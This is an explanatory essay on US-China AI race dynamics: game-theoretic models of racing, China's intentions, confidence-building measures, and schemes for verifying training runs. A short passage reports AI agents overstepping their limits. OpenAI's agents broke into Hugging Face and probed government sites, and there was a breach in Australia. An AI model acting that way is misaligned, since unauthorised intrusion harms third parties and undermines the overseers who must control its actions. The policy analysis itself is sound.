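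The countries may also disagree about which world they are in. If one thinks it is in the first world, it will race. The other may be sure it is in the second, but it will race too if it sees its rival racing. So convincing one government that racing is very dangerous isn't enough to prevent a race.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also start from a prisoner's dilemma. They then lower the value of a race between two countries, because it adds risks, and the value of racing alone, because a lead may not bring dominance. They rank racing alone no higher than shared restraint, so racing no longer leaves a country better off if its rival holds back. They don't say whether a country should race if its rival is certain to. They think no rival is certain to race, and that a country that starts racing makes its rival more likely to do the same.

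### RAND's model

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, work out a general condition for such a dilemma. Two identical countries each choose between developing AI at a normal pace and accelerating by giving safety a lower priority. Exactly one of them will reach AGI first. It receives $A$, and the other receives a smaller benefit $B$ from using the technology later. If only one accelerates, the other still has a chance $x$ of coming first, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both bear a cost $c$ for the extra danger. Accelerating is the best choice whatever the rival does when

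$$(0.5-x)(A-B) > c$$

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating alone, before subtracting the danger. Suppose coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 80%. The gain is then 0.3 × 8, or 2.4. If the danger subtracts 2, both countries accelerate. If it subtracts 3, each prefers the normal pace as long as the other keeps to it. If coming second were worth 5, the gain would fall to 1.5, and a danger of 2 would be enough to make restraint possible.

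In this model, once a country's rival has accelerated, the country does better to accelerate too, however great the danger. It will bear the cost $c$ either way, and accelerating improves its chance of coming first.

Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that choose whether to accelerate in every round until AGI arrives, and that benefit from ordinary AI in the meantime. Suppose the danger lowers a country's payoff by only 1, so that a single choice would lead to a race. In each round without AGI, a country gets 1 if both keep to the normal pace, 0.5 if both accelerate, and 1.5 if it accelerates alone. Each threatens to accelerate in every later round if the other ever does. With these numbers, the threat keeps both at the normal pace if AGI has a 40% chance of arriving in each round, but not if the chance is 50%. Restraint is harder when countries believe AGI is imminent, because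 they have little to lose from future punishment.

Repetition doesn't always help. In Root's model, which allows the countries to sabotage each other, it strengthens the incentive to compete.

The RAND model assumes that both countries have the same information and agree about the danger, which real governments may not. It also assumes that one country accelerating alone is no less dangerous than two. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge both limits. The second matters a lot, because a country would have a reason to drop out if doing so made the world safer. In the second small game, for example, if a race between two countries had a 45% risk of catastrophe instead of 40%, dropping out (−6) would be better than racing back (−6.25).

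### The "suicide region"

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers the end of a race, when each country can already deploy AGI. Let $V$ be the value of AGI to the country that deploys it first, $\pi$ the chance that it is safe, $D$ the damage to each country if it isn't, and $I$ the cost of deploying it. If the winner takes everything, the leader and the follower can expect

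$$L = \pi V - (1-\pi)D - I \qquad\qquad F = -(1-\pi)D$$

The expected damage, $(1-\pi)D$, is the same whether a country leads or follows, so it doesn't affect which is better. Leading is better whenever $\pi V > I$, however bad the catastrophe would be.

Suppose AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, a catastrophe would subtract 100 from each country's payoff, and deploying AGI subtracts 1 from the deployer's. A country with a rival does better by leading than by following if AGI is worth more than 1.25, since it faces the same danger either way. A country with no rival could avoid the danger by not deploying, so it would deploy only if AGI were worth more than 26.25. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region." If AGI were worth 10, for example, the leader could expect −13 and the follower −20, so each would race to lead despite expecting a loss. Doubling the damage to 200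 raises the upper limit to 51.25 but leaves the lower one at 1.25. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the region without discouraging either country from racing.

Tan's result depends on his assumptions that a race is already under way and that each side expects the other to deploy. The follower gets −20 because its rival immediately deploys an equally dangerous system. If both waited, neither would suffer that loss, and in Tan's own model, more time spent on safety research makes AGI more likely to be safe. The model helps to explain why stopping at the last moment would be hard, but it doesn't show that countries have to get into that position.

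The problem gets worse if a country thinks it is more careful than its rival. If it thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe but its rival's only 70%, following would bring −30 instead of −20, so it has even more reason to go first. Both countries can believe they are the more careful one. By the same reasoning, a country that thought its rival was more careful would have a reason to let it win.

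Tan proposes changing the payoffs. A developer could post a large deposit, which it would lose if it deployed AGI without independent safety certification. In the example, the deposit would have to be 200 to make the developer take into account the damage to both countries, and Tan admits that nobody could post enough to cover a global catastrophe. The winner could also promise to share the prize, but the follower would need to receive about 49% of it. This promise faces the commitment problem, because a country with superintelligence might see no reason to hand over nearly half of its gains.

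### Is China racing?

American officials talk about a race, but American policy has been less consistent. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title and says "it is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race." Yet Rendall and colleagues note that the government has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports and allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that cared above all about reaching AGI first would probably have kept those chips from its main rival.

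China's public plans emphasize using AI more than reaching AGI. The "AI Plus" plan that its State Council issued in August 2025 aims for new AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. That year Chinese regulators also discouraged companies from buying some Nvidia chips, partly to support domestic chipmakers. Discouraging these purchases could help China in a long competition, but it would be a strange choice for a government trying to build AGI as fast as possible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that governments have invested relatively little in the most advanced AI, that researchers still move between countries, and that many leading models are free to download.

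Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named superintelligence as the ultimate goal. Alibaba had promised to spend 380 billion yuan, or about $53 billion, on AI and computing over three years. Amazon alone spent more than twice that on capital projects in 2025.

The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, concludes that people and organizations linked to the United States created almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. Many of them benefit from the story. OpenAI, for example, has argued that restricting its use of copyrighted material would hurt the United States in the race. Zuckerberg wants measures that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals," which would also help Meta. Rendall and colleagues compare this to earlier cases of groups exaggerating foreign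 threats when they had inside information and something to gain.

A warning can be true even if a company profits from it, so this isn't evidence that China has no such program. Ó hÉigeartaigh also relies on what China says and does in public, which may not reveal a secret program. But a crash program on the scale of the leading American companies would need so many chips and so much electricity that it would be hard to hide completely. The evidence fits a race among companies, mostly American, better than a race to AGI between two governments. That could change quickly if Chinese leaders came to believe what American officials say about the stakes.

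### The calls to slow down

In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier," Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment, ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). The statement Clark published asks for less at first, because governments would need its tools for pacing AI research before they could agree to use them.

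A company can let in evaluators even if nobody else does, because evaluators needn't slow it down much. Coordinating the pace of progress is harder, since a company that slows down alone may lose the race. Zuckerberg, who thinks a month's delay could endanger American leadership, would be hard to persuade.

OpenAI has twice slowed down alone. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, it paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it stopped training its latest models until it had better safeguards, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). Tan predicts that a limited disaster wouldn't stop a race, because the winner would still take everything, but these pauses suggest that OpenAI didn't think a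 few weeks would decide the race. The pauses are weaker evidence about governments, which have more to fear from each other than two American companies do.

Washington rejected slowing down. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump declaring "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisting that the United States would stay ahead of China. He later said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes," according to CBS News's *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026). Beijing agreed that month to hold talks on AI with Washington, but that does not commit it to slowing down. If Chinese leaders take Trump at his word, they have a reason to speed up, even if they would prefer that neither country race.

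## What could lower the risk of war while competition continues?

Rivals can make war less likely without ending their competition, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with a hotline and rules for warships. The United States and China have begun to make similar agreements about AI, but none is binding, and one is known only from an American official's description.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

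American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in May 2024. That November, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons," as Erica Lonergan, a scholar of international security, writes in War on the Rocks (2026). The agreement covers only that decision, so a government could respect it and still let AI detect incoming missiles or recommend a response, the uses most likely to mislead a leader.

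The talks then lapsed for two years. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds the gap remarkable given how fast AI was developing. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would talk about AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

The two governments wanted different things from the earlier talks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and treated the talks as a way to manage a specific risk. China seemed to see them more as a way to stabilize the whole relationship, like its climate talks with the United States. China suspended the climate talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, so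 it might also suspend an AI channel during a crisis over Taiwan, when the channel would matter most.

Xi visited Washington in September 2026, and each government published its own account of the results. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026," and a communication channel for "SI incidents" (quoted in full in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists the same two commitments but uses "AI" throughout, even though the White House said both sides had agreed to say "super intelligence." It also mentions a plan for the two militaries to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible."

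The difference in vocabulary is harmless as long as both sides mean AI in general. Neither government defined what counts as an incident, which is a bigger problem. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that Trump and Xi's next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that the alert channel still wasn't working days before the meeting and that senior officials were contacting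 each other directly.

Trump and Xi met on November 19. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports only a general remark by Xi that both countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. It doesn't mention military decisions or a session of the new dialogue. At a three-way summit the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin promised talks on reducing nuclear risks but set no date. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin said nobody would have to comply with their declaration.

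Bessent was much more specific the next day, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA found that no written statement released after the talks contained this.

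Bessent's two phrases also set different standards. A ship's computer that shoots down a missile without waiting for the captain has made a military decision with no human involved, but few people would call that a major military action. A general who approved an AI's plan of attack after ten seconds would still count as "involved." Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay in human hands.

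| Date | Agreement | Written down by both governments? | What could the other side check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes | Almost nothing |
| September 2026 | A regular dialogue on AI | Yes | Whether the meetings take place |
| September 2026 | A channel for AI incidents | Yes | Whether somebody answers, but not whether the reports are complete |
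| November 2026 | Humans take part in major military decisions | No, only Bessent has described it | Almost nothing |

### What the Cold War record suggests

Lonergan classes the September agreements as confidence-building measures, which are non-binding steps that make rivals less likely to misread each other. They don't limit anyone's AI or change who is ahead, and they include no way to enforce or verify compliance.

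The best-known example is the hotline the superpowers set up in 1963. During the Cuban Missile Crisis the year before, Washington had needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's messages. President Johnson used the hotline during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship USS Liberty, apparently by mistake. He told Moscow that the planes he was sending toward the ship were only going to investigate. Without the message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was joining the war.

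Other measures dealt with everyday encounters. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed not to aim their guns at each other's ships in mock attacks, and their officers met every year to discuss complaints. Under the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, countries in Europe and North America announced exercises of more than 25,000 troops three weeks in advance. In 1987 the superpowers agreed to set up centers to exchange information about nuclear risks, and in 2013 Washington and Moscow extended the centers' role to cyber incidents. On October 31, 2016, President Obama used the hotline to warn Putin about interfering in the American election.

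Obama had no way to make Putin heed his warning. Countries can also drop these measures when they most need them. In 2023, while fighting in Ukraine, Russia announced that it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a successor to the Helsinki measures. Lonergan adds that governments can get so absorbed in negotiating that they lose sight of the military benefits. But she points out that even a broken agreement can be useful, because a rival that departs from its usual behavior gives early warning of trouble.

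She sees some reason for optimism because the superpowers agreed on such measures at all. It is hard to know how much they helped, since nuclear weapons also gave both sides a strong reason to be careful. The Liberty message is better evidence that the measures helped than the absence of war is, because it addressed a specific misunderstanding that could have occurred within minutes.

AI can cause similar misunderstandings. According to Lonergan, a false AI-generated intelligence report almost led to war between the United States and China in spring 2026, while American forces were fighting Iran. A working channel would let officials who doubted such a report ask the other government about it.

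Some lessons from the Cold War apply poorly to AI. Armies and navies controlled the weapons that the superpowers worried about, while companies build and run most advanced AI. OpenAI, for example, took weeks to notice the Medicare breach in Australia. Presidents can't use a hotline to share news they don't have, so the US-China channel will depend on companies being required to report incidents to their own governments. Ships and large military exercises are also easy to see, whereas a government could try to hide an AI incident. And two automated systems could do a lot of damage to each other before anyone had time to use the hotline.

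China has also been less willing than the Soviet Union to talk in a crisis. After an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, Beijing declined a call from the US defense secretary. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, think talks between the two countries can last if they are regular, narrow and useful to both sides. Their model is the agreement under which American and Chinese officers have discussed safety at sea since 1998. Its history suggests that regular meetings can work in normal times, but China canceled these meetings too after Pelosi's visit, and they resumed only in 2024.

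### Making an explanation believable

A phone call between governments may not reassure the one that receives it. Suppose that when the faulty American program disables some Chinese radars, Chinese leaders think there is a 10% chance that an attack has begun. An innocent American government would certainly call to explain. If an attacker would make the same call 80% of the time, the call lowers the Chinese estimate only to about 8%.

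Suppose the United States also keeps its bombers on the ground, in view of Chinese satellites, until China has repaired the radars. If an attacker would do this only 5% of the time, the estimate falls to about half a percent. An explanation is much more convincing when it comes with a step an attacker would be very reluctant to take. Officials would struggle to devise and approve such steps during a crisis, so the planned memorandum between the two militaries would be more useful if it listed some in advance.

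### Protect, threaten or reassure

Believable explanations help with accidents, but a government might also attack deliberately to stop a rival's AI. In the Perry World House collection, Mueller describes three ways to prevent such an attack. A country can harden, hide or duplicate its AI facilities so that an attack would probably fail. It can threaten to retaliate. Or it can reassure its rival, for example by being open about its work or sharing technology, so that the rival prefers to leave things as they are.

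Protection and reassurance change different terms in the rough condition for a preventive attack, $p\,s\,L > r\,N$. Protection lowers $s$, the chance that an attack would work. Reassurance lowers $p$, the chance that the rival will come to dominate the leader's country, or $L$, the loss if it does. The table is again for a leader who expects AGI to decide everything, with the loss from nuclear war ($N$) set at 300. It lists the highest risk of nuclear war ($r$) that she would accept.

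| What the rival does | $p$ | $s$ | $L$ | Highest risk of nuclear war she would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 50% | 100 | 13% |
| Protects its data centers | 80% | 20% | 100 | 5.3% |
| Persuades her that it probably won't use AI against her country | 40% | 50% | 100 | 6.7% |
| Shares enough that falling behind would cost her country less | 80% | 50% | 40 | 5.3% |
| All three | 40% | 20% | 40 | 1.1% |

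The numbers are invented, but the effects multiply, so several moderate measures can do more than one strong one. Threats, by contrast, raise the risk the leader would run without changing how much risk she will tolerate.

Each approach has a weakness. Threats are hard to make believable against limited or deniable attacks, as Mueller notes, because the victim of a cyberattack or an assassination may not know whom to punish. Burying data centers to protect them can alarm a rival, because a government planning to dominate the world would do the same, and the rival might attack before the work is finished. Reassurance works only if the rival believes it. The approaches can also undermine each other, because a country that hides its computers can't be very open about them.

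Frelinger and Mueller's "AGI Rideout" strategy relies mainly on protection. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's fast-changing AI weapons. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to leave American leaders with as many options as possible afterward, rather than to win the race or slow it.

A major advantage of this plan is that the United States could start now, without China's agreement. Backup power, spare equipment and better cybersecurity would be useful even if AGI never arrived. The main weakness is that planners would have to prepare for weapons nobody has invented yet. If countering those weapons required AI as good as the rival's, the United States would have to keep up with the rival's research, and the strategy would start to look like a race. China might also see the countermeasures as preparation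 for an attack.

Mazarr also relies on resilience in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. As an alternative to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, he also suggests that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI programs. They would work together against dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, and avoid using new capabilities in ways that suggest a plan to subjugate others. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI and keep investing enough to avoid falling decisively behind.

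Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to solve the problem, but he sees promises as a foundation for further measures. He also expects superintelligence to arrive through a thousand small steps and unevenly across fields, so that neither country gains a complete advantage at once. This assumption is the weakest part of his plan, because gradual change gives nobody much reason to attack in the first place. If an intelligence explosion took a few months, a rival's promise could become worthless before a government's own defenses were ready. His plan includes "shock absorbers" for such moments, but they would have to be in place beforehand.

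### A cartel for military AI

Vaynman and Volpe, also writing in the Perry World House collection, propose making military AI easy to tell apart from civilian AI. They think AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear weapons need specialized facilities that outsiders can often find, but the same AI model might plan deliveries for both a supermarket and an army. To check how a country was using the model, inspectors would have to look into both the country's military and economic secrets.

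A small group of leading countries and companies would form an "AI cartel" instead of a treaty open to everyone. Members would agree on standards that mark military systems, such as watermarks that others can verify, separate hardware or special safety procedures. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, since they could charge governments more for approved systems, keep access to valuable markets and get public help with the cost of complying.

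Making military AI easy to distinguish from civilian AI could reduce false alarms about weapons. If military drones had to run on a distinct type of chip, for example, China wouldn't need to suspect every American delivery drone. But an army that planned to cheat could secretly use civilian chips. The distinction would also do little to ease the fear that motivates a preventive attack on AI research. An intelligence explosion would probably begin inside a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, on civilian computers and for civilian purposes, and a rival might fear it as much as a military project.

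The obvious members are also forming groups without each other. Just before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. VOA reported that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, when asked about the declaration, said China opposed "closed, exclusive groupings" in AI.

### Why is it so hard to check?

Under New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons until it expired in February 2026, inspectors could visit the other side's bases up to 18 times a year and count the weapons there. Inspectors can't count AI in this way. They might confirm that a drone's software requires human permission to fire, but an engineer could remove that requirement with an update after they left.

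Monitoring can also endanger the country that allows it. In "Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (2020), Coe and Vaynman argue that monitoring good enough to catch cheating may reveal how to attack the country being monitored. An inspector who learned where China keeps its best chips, and how it cools them, would have much of the information a saboteur needs.

Most proposals therefore focus on large training runs, which need many chips and a lot of electricity. A data center with 100,000 AI chips uses about 140 megawatts, which is more than 100,000 American homes use, so satellites and power records have a good chance of revealing it. But the number of chips needed for a given result keeps falling. If it fell by two-thirds a year, a training run that needs 100,000 chips now would need about five megawatts and 3,700 chips after three years, few enough to fit in an ordinary warehouse.

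"What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?" (Shavit, 2023) sets out how inspectors could check the training runs themselves:

1. Governments keep track of who buys advanced chips, so that nobody builds up a large secret stock.
2. Each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model in its memory.
3. The developer keeps a record of how it trained each model.
4. Inspectors take a sample of the chips and test whether the snapshots fit the record, for instance by repeating a small part of the training.

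Inspectors wouldn't need to examine every chip, since a rule-breaking run would use thousands of them and a random sample would probably include some. But a government that already had a secret stock of chips could avoid the system. The snapshots would also need strong protection because they contain the developer's most valuable secret.

These ideas are more developed in theory than in practice. "Verifying International Agreements on AI" (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six overlapping layers of checks, so that if one failed, others might still catch a violation. The layers combine security features inside the chips, separate devices attached to the chips, and people, such as whistleblowers. As of 2025, nobody had built or thoroughly tested some of the technology.

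Location checks are closer to use. A chip can answer a signal from a computer whose position is known, and since nothing travels faster than light, an answer that arrives within ten milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometers away. Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill in May 2025 that would require such checks on exported chips, and in December Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional software to do them. These checks can help catch smugglers, but they don't show what a chip is computing. They also serve American export controls rather than a mutual agreement. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in its H20 chips, so Beijing may be unwilling to rely on monitoring hardware that an American company designed. The two countries would probably have to develop the devices together or check each other's designs.

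### Would sharing the benefits help?

A country that expected to gain from a rival's superintelligence would have less reason to attack it. But the commitment problem would apply to the rival's promise to share. In the earlier example, country B could expect 10 from going to war now, while A could credibly offer only 4.8, because A would soon be able to get 16 by fighting. To match the 10, A would have to give B everything this year and a share of the future worth about 9.5. That would leave A with 10.5, so A would keep its promise only if breaking it reduced A's payoff by a further 5.5, more than a quarter of everything at stake.

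At their 1986 summit in Reykjavik, President Reagan offered to share American missile-defense technology with the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev answered that he couldn't take the offer seriously when the United States wouldn't even share equipment for dairies. Chinese leaders could respond to a similar offer the same way today. Three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The Treasury, whose secretary was leading the talks on AI, helped write the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

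What a country shares matters as much as whether its rival believes the promise to share. Cheap medicines and a share of the profits would help a rival that feared becoming poor but do little for one that feared domination, since a dominant country could stop the payments. Sharing the AI itself would narrow the gap in power. With the same numbers, A's chance of winning a war would rise from 40% to 90% without sharing, and a peaceful deal becomes possible if A shares enough to keep that chance at or below about 63%. A would then have given up more than half of its military gain, which few governments would do for a rival.

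Shared technology can also end up in weapons. From the 1950s, the United States and other countries helped many governments build civilian nuclear reactors in return for promises of peaceful use. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. A copy of an advanced AI model would be easier to misuse than a reactor, because its new owner could remove the safeguards and make more copies.

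Sharing safety tests, as Bessent proposed, would be much less risky. If American researchers found a reliable way to tell whether a model could help a terrorist make a virus, the United States would be safer if Chinese developers used it too. Some tests could still give away secrets, since a list of what a government checks for may reveal what its own models can do. The two countries could start with tests for dangers both already know about.
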